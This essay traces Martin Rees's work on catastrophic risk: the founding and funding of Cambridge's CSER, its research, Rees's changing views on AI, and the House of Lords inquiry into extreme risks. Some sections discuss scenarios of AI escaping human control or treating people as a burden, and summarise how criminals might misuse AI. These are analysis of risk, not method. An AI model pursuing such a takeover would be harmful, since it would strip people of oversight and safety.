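Sources give different founding dates for the centre. Price dates it from the launch of its website in June 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* gives November 2012. That document is part of the University's philosophy submission to the Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public research money each British university gets. A later job advertisement, the University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, gives 2015, when the centre first had its own researchers.

 

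Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did most of the work in between. He had managed research programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, and he joined the Cambridge project in November 2012. He told Hebden that people wrongly assume a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders. Early sponsors paid for a year of workshops, publicity and grant-writing. CSER's application to the European Research Council for a grant called "A New Science of Existential Risk" reached the final round but failed.

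In April 2015 Hebden wrote that the centre "isn't really there", at least as a physical place. Three postdoctoral researchers were due that summer. Shahar Avin started in September 2015, nearly three years after the centre was announced, and at least four more researchers arrived between January 2016 and January 2017. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the main early project, Managing Extreme Technological Risk, according to Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*. By early 2020 the centre had four research themes, which CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* lists as biological risks, the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

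In December 2015 Cambridge announced a separate centre for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which grew out of CSER. The Leverhulme Trust provided £10 million, and the centre had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price led it and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop it. The new centre could study the effects of AI on work, law and daily life, whether or not they threatened civilisation. Since November 2023 both centres have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and Rees spoke at its opening, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

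Private donors have paid for much of CSER's work. In *Fundraising Success*, CSER thanks the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the Grantham Foundation, the Isaac Newton Trust and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The largest grant with a published figure came from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on the same risks. The institute's *University of Cambridge* lists the grant as $1 million and says the charity's support allowed CSER to offer its next director a five-year post.

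That director was Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, who took over from Ó hÉigeartaigh in July 2023. CSER (2023) mentioned his earlier research programme on planetary threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. He left after about eighteen months to become a vice dean at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)*, the advertisement for his successor, offered a one-year post from January 2025. The post might become permanent if the centre's new master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience succeeded, and the director would have to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". Closure was a real risk, since Oxford had shut the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

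S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. She works on nuclear war, collective action over climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in May 2026, after the advertised year had passed, when the centre launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports her warning that a new arms race may be under way. The master's degree seems to have done well enough to justify hiring. The university's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* calls it popular and seeks a new lecturer to start by September 2026, though that post is also for a fixed term.

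### What the researchers produced

Rees's part in the research was small. He advised the staff, chiefly on biological weapons, and co-wrote a few papers. He also co-edited *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field that collects its main arguments for students. The University's assessment document lists nine people who did the underlying research, and Rees is not one of them, though he appears as a co-author of one paper.

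That paper, "Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks", came out in the journal *Futures* in 2018 with Avin as first author. Earlier writers had mostly listed dangers by cause, such as asteroids, viruses and bombs. Avin, Rees and their colleagues instead asked, for each scenario, which system that people depend on would fail, how the damage would spread around the world, and why attempts to prevent or limit it would fail.

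A volcanic eruption could dim the Sun, and an engineered virus could keep farm workers and lorry drivers at home. These dangers have different causes and spread differently, but both can cut off the food supply, so the same food reserves would help in either case. A list of causes hides that overlap. The method is useful for finding such shared weaknesses and for noticing scenarios that nobody has studied. It gives no probabilities, so a government cannot use it to decide which danger to tackle first.

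The staff's best-known report is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2018. It began with a 2017 workshop in Oxford that CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute organised together. Its 26 authors included Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and staff of the AI company OpenAI, but not Rees. They asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over roughly the next five years, and left out accidents. They combined published research with expert judgement and wrote short scenarios of possible attacks.

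They expected AI to make existing attacks easier to carry out, to make some new ones possible, and to change what a typical attack looks like. For example, a criminal who wants to fool a particular person by email has to research the victim and write a convincing message. This takes time, so most criminals send the same crude message to millions. Software that does the research and writing lets them send personal messages to many people. They found similar effects in physical attacks, such as drone attacks, and in political propaganda. They recommended that researchers consider misuse before they publish, and that they adopt practices from computer security, where people who find a flaw often warn the maker before they tell the public.

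The report fits Rees's argument about small groups better than it fits Tallinn's fear of a machine beyond human control, since every danger it describes requires a person who means harm. It describes plausible mechanisms but does not measure the risks. Experts at a workshop can think of many attacks, but they could only guess at the motives and defences that determine how often each will happen.

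Cambridge claims that the report changed behaviour. In early 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because of the risk of misuse, and the University describes this as following the report's recommendation. The timing suggests that the report may have had some influence, but OpenAI staff had helped to write it, so the company was already considering the problem and might have made the same choice anyway.

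Bonnie Wintle led a 2017 study of biological engineering, published in *eLife*, with some thirty European and American experts. They began with 70 possible developments and, over several rounds, cut these to 20 that seemed new, globally important and little known outside the field. The final list includes organisms engineered to make illegal drugs and general-purpose methods for responding quickly to new pandemics. Repeated rounds of scoring and discussion give quieter members more influence than an ordinary meeting would. The result still depends on who takes part, and the list ranks topics for attention without estimating how likely any of them is to cause harm.

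CSER also gave critics of dangerous research a place to argue with the people who did it. At a seminar in March 2015, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch attacked experiments that had made the H5N1 influenza virus spread through the air between ferrets. He estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths, equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills two million people. He told Hebden that the work would be too dangerous even if his estimate were a thousand times too high. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written one of the studies, replied that the results help governments decide whether to stockpile drugs or cull poultry before a natural pandemic starts. That is a reason to do some risky research, but by Lipsitch's estimate, a year of the H5N1 work in one laboratory would have to save at least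 2,000 lives on average to justify the risk.

Some of the staff disagreed with Rees about where the biological danger lies. At the 2021 panel, Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist at the centre, thought it very unlikely that a single terrorist could then kill large numbers of people, though that might change within 10 or 20 years. The panel noted that states had run the largest weapons programmes and that people had perhaps worried too much about bioterrorism. Rees called for more research on extreme climate change, describing outcomes that might be less than 5 per cent likely but twenty times worse. At exactly 5 per cent, such an outcome has the same expected loss as the ordinary harm if that harm were certain.

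The centre's clearest political result is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. Natalie Jones and others proposed such a group in a 2018 paper, and CSER researchers then helped to set it up and ran its office for the first year. Its coordinator told the University that the group would not exist without their research. This is better evidence of influence than the OpenAI case, because the proposal, the people and the result are clearly connected. But an all-party group cannot make law, and the University's document does not show that the group's meetings made any catastrophe less likely.

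### "Democratising Risk" and its critics

In December 2021 two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER, criticised it in a paper called "Democratising Risk". They thought the study of global catastrophes vital, but argued that its leading approach rested on values that few people share.

They called it the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three ideas. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Total utilitarianism judges an outcome by the sum of well-being in it, so a larger happy population is better. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in deciding what to do now. Together, these ideas imply that losing a vast future among the stars would be the worst possible outcome.

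A definition can contain such values. CSER's definition of existential risk, as Ó hÉigeartaigh gave it to Sergay in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, refers to humanity's potential for "future flourishing". People who agree about every fact could still disagree about what flourishing is. If humanity permanently gave up advanced technology and lived peacefully on farms, a transhumanist would consider it an existential catastrophe, while someone else would consider it a fair success. Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted researchers to separate the study of how extinction or collapse might happen from the question of which futures are best.

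Their second complaint was that a small, unrepresentative group was recommending policies that would affect everyone. They thought some of the remedies under discussion, such as very wide surveillance, were themselves dangerous, and that the field relied on a few rich donors who tended to share its outlook. In a post that accompanied the paper, the two wrote that some colleagues had warned them they might lose funding or jobs over it. They proposed a wider range of researchers and funders, and more public deliberation over policy.

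Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people in the field discuss their work, replied at length. Some welcomed the paper. Others objected that it treated a varied group of writers as a single school and made too many claims to argue properly for each. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, one of the paper's main targets, gives several reasons to care about extinction that a person can accept without being a utilitarian, including duties to people alive now and to the past generations who built civilisation. Some readers also doubted that donors had punished anyone for dissent.

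The objection about a single school seems right, and Rees is a good example because his main concern, the collapse of present civilisation, needs no utilitarian theory of the far future. He also asked, long before Cremer and Kemp, who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf. But the criticism of remedies applies to him, since *Our Final Century* considered surveillance that could serve a tyrant.

The evidence on money is mixed. CSER's donors include environmental and general scientific charities with no particular attachment to longtermism. But Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which helped to pay for the director's post, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so part of the centre's income can be traced to one of its own founders. Kemp's employment there shows that the centre could tolerate a critic, but not how free a researcher on a short contract,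 who still had to win the next grant, would feel to become one.

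## Artificial intelligence in his books, 2003 to 2022

Jaan Tallinn helped found the Cambridge centre because he feared AI. Rees shared some of that worry, but AI began as a short, speculative topic in his books, and engineered disease remained his chief fear. By 2018 he gave AI slightly more pages than biotechnology, though most of them were about jobs, privacy and cars, and very few were about a machine that people cannot control.

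### Borrowed ideas in 2003

*Our Final Century* discusses intelligent machines mainly in its second chapter, "Technology Shock", alongside other ways science might alter human beings. Rees drew on four older writers.

Rees drew on I. J. Good's account of an intelligence explosion for the idea that a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks, could be the last invention humans need to make. Good added the condition, quoted in Rough Type's *The last invention*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". When Rees repeats the claim in later work, he leaves out the condition and asks separately whether such a machine would stay docile. The claim is good news only if the condition holds, because a machine that nobody could control might also be our last invention if it left us unable to make another.

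Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, supplied the word "singularity" for the moment when self-improving machines advance beyond human understanding. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era soon after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic. In a passage that Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)* reproduces, he forecast that machines would match human intelligence "within a quarter century" and that people would gain longer lives and sharper minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring have replaced it. He also thought that people might join them by transferring their minds into machines.

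Rees borrowed these mechanisms but not the timetables. He wrote only that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention. Kurzweil wants his body frozen if he dies before medicine can keep him alive indefinitely, a hope Rees does not share. In *On the Future*, Rees (2021) recalls telling a group of Californian cryonics enthusiasts that he would "rather end my days in an English churchyard than a Californian refrigerator".

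In 2003, Rees ranked biological risks far above those from AI. He had bet money on a biological catastrophe by 2020 and made no such bet about AI. Universe Today's reviewer listed the book's doomsday scenarios as environmental disaster, bioterrorism and exotic physics experiments. Rees probably gave AI less weight because the book's main argument is about what a few people could do with powerful tools. A machine with its own goals could do harm without a fanatic or careless technician, so it did not fit that argument.

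*From Here to Infinity* (2011) did not change the order. It prints the four Reith Lectures, none of which is mainly about AI.

In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) described the danger more specifically. He imagined a "hyper-computer" that would give whoever controlled it dominance over international finance and strategy. He also imagined one with a mind of its own that might get into the internet and the everyday devices connected to it, and treat humans as an encumbrance. His "worst nightmare" in that lecture was still an environmental fanatic with a virus. The introduction to his article *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015) warns that AI has sent us "hurtling towards a post-human future". Rees himself begins the article by calling scientists "rotten forecasters".

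### On the Future, 2018

*On the Future*, published in October 2018, treats AI as a risk more systematically than Rees's other books do. The 2021 paperback added a preface.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology, including medicine, ageing and engineered viruses | 61–82 |
| How AI works and its everyday uses | 83–90 |
| Jobs, driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons | 90–102 |
| Machines with human-level ability or more | 102–108 |
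| Fragile networks | 108–110 |
| Post-human and alien intelligence | 150–164 |

Rees gives about 26 pages to AI on Earth and 22 to biotechnology, but the page count is a poor guide to how alarmed he was. He spends about six pages on dangerous viruses, which include his bet, his worst nightmare and his view that bioerror and bioterror were possible within ten or fifteen years. He gives about one page to a machine that might turn against people, and much of that page consists of questions.

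The preface has the same priorities. Rees lists disasters that are becoming more likely: a massive cyberattack, bioerror or bioterror, a cascading failure of infrastructure, and accidental nuclear war. AI is not on the list, but he mentions it elsewhere in the preface as an influence on the labour market and as one of the technologies that could bring a good future.

### Near-term harms

Rees's most immediate worry is that nobody knows exactly how a machine-learning system reaches a decision, and engineers cannot always trace a fault. Older programs followed rules that people had written, but nobody writes the final rule in a learning system. The system adjusts itself by working through a huge number of examples, such as millions of photographs, and passes each one through successive layers that pick out lines, edges and then more complicated features.

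Such a system might refuse someone credit, recommend surgery or help decide a prison sentence. Rees thinks that, as a matter of fairness, the person is entitled to the reasons and a chance to contest them, even if the machine is right more often than the official it replaced.

Rees asked whether AI will create as many jobs as it destroys, as railways and electrification did, and left the question open. He expected machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail distribution, along with routine legal work, accountancy, medical diagnosis and computer coding. Plumbers and gardeners seemed safer to him because their work varies so much from place to place. He was more definite that governments should redistribute the wealth of digital companies, preferably by paying for many more carers and other useful workers, and he doubted that a universal income would work as well. He reasoned that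 rich people, who have the freest choice, spend heavily on personal attention from other people.

He also worried about poor countries. East Asian economies grew by undercutting Western wages, but Africa and the Middle East may never get the same opportunity if robots make manufacturing cheap in rich countries.

Surveillance troubled Rees because it shifts power from governments to companies. A "multinational quasi-monopoly" would hold records of everyone's movements, health and spending. Employers could already watch their workers more closely than the strictest old-fashioned boss could. Facial recognition might let train passengers identify strangers, and fake videos might become so convincing that nobody could trust visual evidence.

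Rees was fairly confident about all these harms, since engineers already understood the main technologies. The harms included weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision. He doubted that a treaty against such weapons would work, because each country would fear that others were building them anyway.

Rees also extended his older argument about small groups to AI. In a Sunday Times interview about the book, which CSER reproduces in part, the newspaper listed AI with cyberattacks and new viruses, and Rees predicted that such technologies would "empower small groups or individuals". In that argument, the danger comes from people using AI as a tool.

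### Dependence on fragile networks

Networks can be dangerous even without clever machines. Rees (2015), in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, described a world that relies on electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery. If supply chains broke down, supermarket shelves would be empty within days. In 2018 he added that a city without electricity would become uninhabitable and anarchic within a few days.

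AI deepens this dependence. Rees notes that it is especially good at running complicated networks such as a power grid or city traffic, and that Google claimed energy savings of 40 per cent after it let a machine manage the energy use of its data centres. He does not connect these benefits with his point about untraceable faults, but together they suggest a bad bargain, in which a grid operator might save money every day and then be unable to find the error that had shut the grid down.

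He calls such breakdowns rare and gives no probability. He writes that a worldwide collapse might be temporary, or might do so much damage that the survivors could never rebuild. There is better evidence for this risk than for superintelligence, because large networks have already failed, as in the financial crisis of 2008. Those failures are evidence for a temporary setback, but people repaired them fairly quickly, so they provide hardly any evidence for a permanent one.

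### Machines that exceed human ability

Rees took this possibility seriously mainly because of AI's recent progress in games. Expert players had helped to program Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, learned from past games and by playing against itself. It succeeded several years earlier than its makers had expected. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and became world-class within a day.

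Rees also saw large obstacles. AlphaGo's hardware used hundreds of kilowatts, while its opponent's brain ran on about 30 watts and could do much more than play Go. Games also suit machines because a computer can play millions of them and learn immediately whether it has won. Real-life tasks are slower and rarely have a clear score. Rees quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a machine that scrambles eggs, chews wires and pokes its finger into electric sockets, but gets no feedback strong enough to guide its next action.

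Rees describes the problem of controlling AI briefly but well. An AI must have a goal, but it is hard to give it common sense about when other things matter more. He wants machines that would not pursue a goal obsessively and would stop before violating ethical norms, but he does not explain how to build them.

Rees reports that experts disagreed about the urgency. Russell and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wanted guidelines for responsible innovation, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the danger too distant to worry about. Rees was sure only of the direction of progress. He wrote that machines might surpass people within decades or might take centuries, and that nobody could yet separate what may happen from what will remain science fiction. He advised avoiding any scenario in which a machine takes over, however improbable it seems, because so much is at stake. He had applied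 the same expected-loss reasoning to colliders, where, unlike with AI, evidence from cosmic rays had put an upper bound on the probability of disaster.

### Limits that machines have since passed

Rees described most of these obstacles as temporary, and some have been overcome quickly. In 2014 he wrote that robots "can't tie your shoelaces or cut your toenails". By 2018 he wrote only that they were clumsier than a child at such tasks. Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying shoelaces in 2024 and another folding origami in March 2025. These were the company's own demonstrations, and a child still copes far better than a robot in an unfamiliar room.

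He also doubted that driverless cars would ever be safe in ordinary mixed traffic, and expected the public to resist them. By spring 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in American cities. Its researchers reported that year that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, and the figures come from a few cities, so they do not settle Rees's doubt about small, winding roads. He was right that most drivers would keep their jobs for some time.

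Rees's biggest misjudgement was about how machines would learn about people. He thought they would have to watch us in our homes and workplaces, which is slow, and that we would accept them as intelligent beings only after they had overcome this barrier. Language models instead learned from the enormous amount of text that people had already written. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego asked people to hold two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a human and one with a program, and to say which was the human. When the program was GPT-4.5 with instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, they judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time. The experiment does not show that the program understands anything. Rees had also left that question open, and allowed that machines might be "idiot savants".

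### Why he expects electronic successors

Rees is more confident about the far future than about the next few decades. He thinks electronic intelligence will eventually dominate, partly because chemistry and metabolism limit how large and fast a living brain can become. Human brains may already be close to that limit. They are far more efficient than AlphaGo's hardware, but engineers can keep making computers bigger.

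Space is also dangerous for living bodies. The first settlers on Mars would be badly suited to life there, so they would have a strong motive to redesign themselves with genetic techniques and electronic implants. No regulator on Earth could stop them. Their descendants, Rees told Undark, would be "maybe flesh and blood, but more likely electronic". An electronic being would not need air, might prefer to live without gravity, and would not mind a journey of many thousands of years to another star.

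The third consideration is time. Natural selection took nearly four billion years to produce humans from the first organisms, while technology changes within decades, and billions of years still lie ahead. Rees infers that any alien intelligence we detect will probably be electronic too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a species has advanced technology for 10,000 years while it is flesh and blood, and its machine successors then last a billion years. An astronomer who discovered that civilisation at a random moment would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it in its biological stage.

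This calculation assumes that the machines last. Rees himself suggests that intelligent life may face a "bottleneck" at the stage we have now reached, and a civilisation that failed at that stage would leave no machines to find. We also know of only one technological species, and it has not yet made the transition.

*The End of Astronauts* (2022), which Rees wrote with the astronomy writer Donald Goldsmith, applies part of this thinking to the present century. They argue that robots can explore the solar system more cheaply than people and without risking lives, and that better AI keeps reducing the advantages of sending people. In 2018 Rees had conceded that a rover on Mars might miss discoveries that no human geologist could overlook. Rees and Goldsmith treat AI as a useful tool in this argument and hardly compare it with biotechnology.

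*If Science Is to Save Us* came out the same year and is largely about how scientists work and how governments use their advice. Its survey of global challenges covers AI, climate change and biotechnology, and Rees still worries more about engineered pathogens than about AI.

### Can a danger also be a welcome successor?

In *On the Future*, Rees calls the prospect that machines will supplant us "cause for optimism", because they might achieve things we could not understand. In her *New Statesman* review, *Reasons to be cheerless*, Ahuja (2018) found him "strangely enervated" about this. She concluded that he could discuss oblivion cheerfully because he had "no special affection for humanity" and saw us as a staging post in evolution.

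Rees writes that an end to the human story would sadden people alive today. His welcome for intelligent machines depends on whether they are conscious. If they are "zombies", which behave intelligently but have no inner life, he thinks the future would be bleak. He expects the rapid changes to happen mostly away from Earth. He "certainly wouldn't wish for" them here, where he says our survival depends on AI remaining "benevolent".

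The two views are consistent if they concern different events. A machine that seized control this century would be a catastrophe for billions of people, whatever it later achieved. A slow succession that volunteers began on other planets need not take anything from those who stayed behind. It is therefore reasonable to fear the first and hope for the second. A catastrophe on Earth might also prevent the later succession, which is another reason to avoid it.

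Some of his writing does not fit this reading. Rees writes "cause for optimism" right after a passage about machines that design better machines, perhaps within decades, and he does not limit that passage to other planets.

The reading also assumes that people will keep AI under control on Earth, and Rees does not explain how. His view of regulation makes this harder to believe. He extended his old comparison with drug laws to AI, telling Undark that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere". If so, one reckless developer might be enough for people to lose control of AI.

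Distance does not solve the problem either. Companies are building the most capable machines here on Earth, long before anyone has settled on Mars. Even machines that developed in deep space could send signals or probes back. They might have no use for a planet, but that would only give them a reason to leave, not make them harmless.

Consciousness is an equally weak safeguard, because nobody knows how to test a machine for it and conscious beings can be cruel. Rees thought it would be depressing if our successors could not appreciate the wonders of the universe, but a machine that could appreciate them might still treat people as a burden.

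## The House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, 2020 to 2026

Rees had complained for years that governments were in denial about unprecedented dangers. In 2020 he persuaded the House of Lords to examine how the British government assessed and planned for them, and he sat on the committee that conducted the inquiry.

The Lords regularly set up temporary committees that study one subject, report and disband. The Liaison Committee recommends the subjects, and in April 2020 it paused the process because of the pandemic. On 17 June the committee took up Rees's proposal, "Risk assessment and risk planning", and invited him to its next meeting (House of Lords, *Decisions Document*, 2020). In July the House heard that the Liaison Committee had chosen his idea and one for an inquiry into sport (House of Lords, 2020). Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, the Conservative peer who chaired the resulting inquiry,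 later said that Rees had proposed it because the chaotic first response to Covid-19 showed how unprepared the country was.

The House appointed the committee on 15 October 2020. Its formal subject was "disruptive national hazards". The House of Lords' *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020) gives floods, heatwaves and pandemics as examples. British officials use "hazard" for a danger without malice and "threat" for a deliberate one. Strictly read, the subject would have covered bioerror but not bioterror, though the members soon included both.

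Twelve peers sat on the committee, including two former Defence Secretaries. They heard 85 witnesses, almost entirely online, and received 99 written submissions. Some witnesses were close to the members. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, told the House in 2023 that Arbuthnot and Rees both belonged to it and that he and eight other commissioners had given evidence. Simon Beard of CSER, the centre Rees co-founded, also gave evidence. Government officials testified too, but the committee was always likely to hear that the country needed to prepare more.

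### How the government scored risks

Every two years the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, then the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, produced a National Security Risk Assessment. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks. The committee set out the method in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021):

1. Each government department looked for dangers in its own field.
2. It wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. This was a judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one.
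3. After outside experts and the Secretariat had checked the scenario, the department scored it from one to five for its likelihood over the next two years, and from one to five for its impact. Each extra point meant a tenfold increase.
4. Senior officials and ministers approved the results, and one department took responsibility for preparing for each risk.

The Secretariat could not formally audit the departments' plans. The full assessment was secret, and the public saw only a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director, told the committee that other governments regarded the assessment as a "gold standard".

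Covid-19 showed how much depended on the choice of scenario. For a decade, officials had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but they had influenza in mind. In the 2017 Register, they projected up to 100 deaths from other new infections. Arbuthnot put the British death toll from Covid-19 at 211,000 by January 2023.

### How a vast risk drops out of the matrix

An example with invented figures shows why the method favours familiar emergencies. Suppose a likelihood of 10 per cent or more scores five, 1 to 10 per cent scores four, and so on down, and any event with at least 1,000 deaths scores five for impact.

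| | Heatwave | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the next two years | 20% | 0.22% |
| Deaths in Britain | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 3 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths in two years | 200 | 2,200 |

Officials would put the heatwave in the top corner of the matrix and the pandemic two squares away, although the expected loss from the pandemic is 11 times as large. The cap on the impact scale causes this error. On scales where each point represents a tenfold increase, adding the probability and impact scores is roughly the same as multiplying probability by harm. If the impact scale continued upwards, a million deaths would score eight, and the pandemic would total 11 points to the heatwave's 10.

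The two-year limit leaves out more of the long-term risk when the annual risk is growing. Suppose the chance of the pandemic is 0.1 per cent in the first year and grows by a fifth every year, as Rees would expect of a spreading technology. The chance is then 0.22 per cent over two years but about 17 per cent over 20. An official who assumed a constant risk and multiplied the two-year figure by ten would get only 2.2 per cent.

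Slow damage is left out for a different reason. According to figures the committee cites, the sea around Britain could be 10 to 30 centimetres higher by 2050 than in the late twentieth century. That may eventually ruin some coastal towns, but hardly any of the harm will occur in the next two years.

Arbuthnot's favourite real example was a solar storm on the scale of the Carrington Event of 1859. He told the House of Lords (2023) that the government used to call this a one-in-100-year risk but changed it to one in 200 because no such storm had come for more than a century. He thought this an odd way to treat probability, but it is less odd than he suggested, because 150 quiet years are about twice as likely if the true rate is one in 200. That is still weak evidence, and on either figure the chance of such a storm in any two years is at most about 2 per cent. Arbuthnot made a better point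 when he said the government should ask whether the country would want to survive such a storm.

### What the committee found

The committee published its report on 3 December 2021. It concluded that British risk planning was secretive, centralised and inflexible. It also found that planners gave too little weight to unlikely disasters with severe effects, neglected long-term risks, and treated each emergency as if it would happen alone.

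The members worried most about cascading failures. A severe solar storm could damage electricity transformers that take weeks or months to repair. Water supplies and mobile phones would soon fail without power. Forecasters would have about 12 hours' notice, and would learn only 15 to 30 minutes beforehand whether the storm would hit the Earth hard. Lord Mair, an engineer on the committee, described a small British case in the 2023 debate. A flood at Lancaster in 2015 cut off electricity to 61,000 properties, and life took six days to return to normal. The hospital had generators, but many people who could no longer reach a doctor or pharmacy went to its emergency department. Some nursing homes had no generators.

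The report has a separate box on biological risk, headed "Biological security, bioterror and bio-error", which is Rees's vocabulary. The committee saw no evidence that anyone had released the Covid-19 virus on purpose, but warned that techniques for engineering a weapon were advancing quickly. Britain had published a Biological Security Strategy in 2018. The strategy's supervisory board was to report to a ministerial sub-committee on threats and hazards, but the government disbanded that sub-committee in July 2019. The committee called the failure to carry out the strategy a significant gap and wanted it fixed as a priority.

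Artificial intelligence was a minor part of the inquiry. The committee took evidence on it as one of several case studies and warned in general terms about the malicious use of new technologies, but none of its 30 recommendations mentions AI. One member said in 2023 that Rees's *On the Future* had encouraged him to join the committee, in the hope of tackling existential risks from technologies such as AI. He found that the government rarely thought more than two years ahead.

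The committee's central idea was "generalised resilience", the capacity to cope with many kinds of shock, including ones nobody has predicted. Tim Watson, a cyber security specialist at Warwick, warned members that preparing too closely for specific disasters can leave a country less able to handle others. The committee still wanted special plans for a short list of very severe risks. This exception matters for Rees's main fear because emergency generators and well-trained volunteers help in most disasters but do not supply a vaccine.

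The committee proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer, to keep up pressure on ministers. The office would set standards and audit departments. The committee also wanted the risk assessment to look five years ahead, or 15 years for long-term, unlikely or especially grave risks.

### The government's answer

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers answered all 30 recommendations.

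| | Recommendation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore the ministers' sub-committee on threats and hazards | Accepted, with a new sub-committee already set up |
| 2 | Independent Office and Chief Risk Officer | Agreed in principle; to consider further |
| 3 | Spending target for resilience | Agreed in principle |
| 4 | Better skills, and training for ministers | Accepted |
| 5 | International agreements and disease surveillance | Accepted |
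| 6 | Legal status for local resilience forums, where emergency services and councils plan together | Agreed in principle |
| 7 | Forum for local planners to share information | Agreed in principle |
| 8 | Enough money for local forums | Accepted, at £7.5 million a year for three years |
| 9 | Involve local forums in the national assessment | Agreed in principle |
| 10 | Clear lines of contact with the devolved governments | Accepted |
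| 11 | Work with insurers on very large risks | Agreed in principle |
| 12 | Legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish audited continuity plans | Refused |
| 13 | Clearer guidance on voluntary groups | Accepted |
| 14 | Build on existing volunteers, and pay them for missed work | Refused to pay; rest left to a later strategy |
| 15 | Public brochure on preparing for emergencies | Agreed in principle |
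| 16 | Consider a residential course for rising leaders | Accepted |
| 17 | Plans for who takes charge in a pandemic and other major crises | Agreed in principle; accepted the pandemic plan |
| 18 | Renew the Biological Security Strategy | Accepted |
| 19 | Redesign the national risk assessment | Agreed in principle; accepted many details |
| 20 | Regular forum with business | Agreed in principle |
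| 21 | Involve large charities in the national assessment | Agreed in principle |
| 22 | Put the public Register on an interactive website | Agreed in principle |
| 23 | Ask community groups about risks | Agreed in principle |
| 24 | Common standards for departments' plans | Agreed in principle |
| 25 | Yearly debate, audits and a joint committee of both Houses | Agreed in principle; accepted the debate |
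| 26 | Rename the Civil Contingencies Secretariat | No verdict |
| 27 | Test plans regularly and publish the lessons | Agreed in principle |
| 28 | Share planning documents with local forums | Agreed in principle |
| 29 | Update official guidance | Accepted |
| 30 | Compulsory emergency plans for the areas below reservoirs | Agreed in principle |

Several peers said in 2023 that the government had accepted all but two of the recommendations. By this count it accepted only nine outright and agreed with 18 in principle. Agreement in principle could mean very little. Lord Berkeley read the answer on the independent Office as a promise to talk about it and "carry on as before". The government said it worried that a new body might weaken the accountability of the ministers responsible for each risk. That concern would be fair if the body took decisions, but the committee wanted it to check decisions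 made by others.

The Cabinet Office conceded more on the risk assessment itself. Officials would use several scenarios where one was not enough, update risks continuously, and treat long-term risks separately. They would look up to five years ahead where possible, but they thought this impossible for many malicious risks because the uncertainty became too great after two years. Bioterror and cyberattacks are malicious risks, so the five-year outlook left out the dangers that Rees thought were rising fastest.

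### The Resilience Framework and Rees's reply

In December 2022 the government published a Resilience Framework based on three principles: a shared understanding of risk, prevention rather than cure, and a role for the whole of society. Ministers promised a head of resilience, a yearly statement to Parliament, a training academy and a national programme of exercises.

The Lords debated the report and the Framework together on 12 January 2023. Arbuthnot called the Framework a good start but found it "shy" about independent challenge. Baroness Twycross, then London's deputy mayor for fire and resilience, was disappointed that the long-promised national strategy had turned into a framework, and asked who would pay for it.

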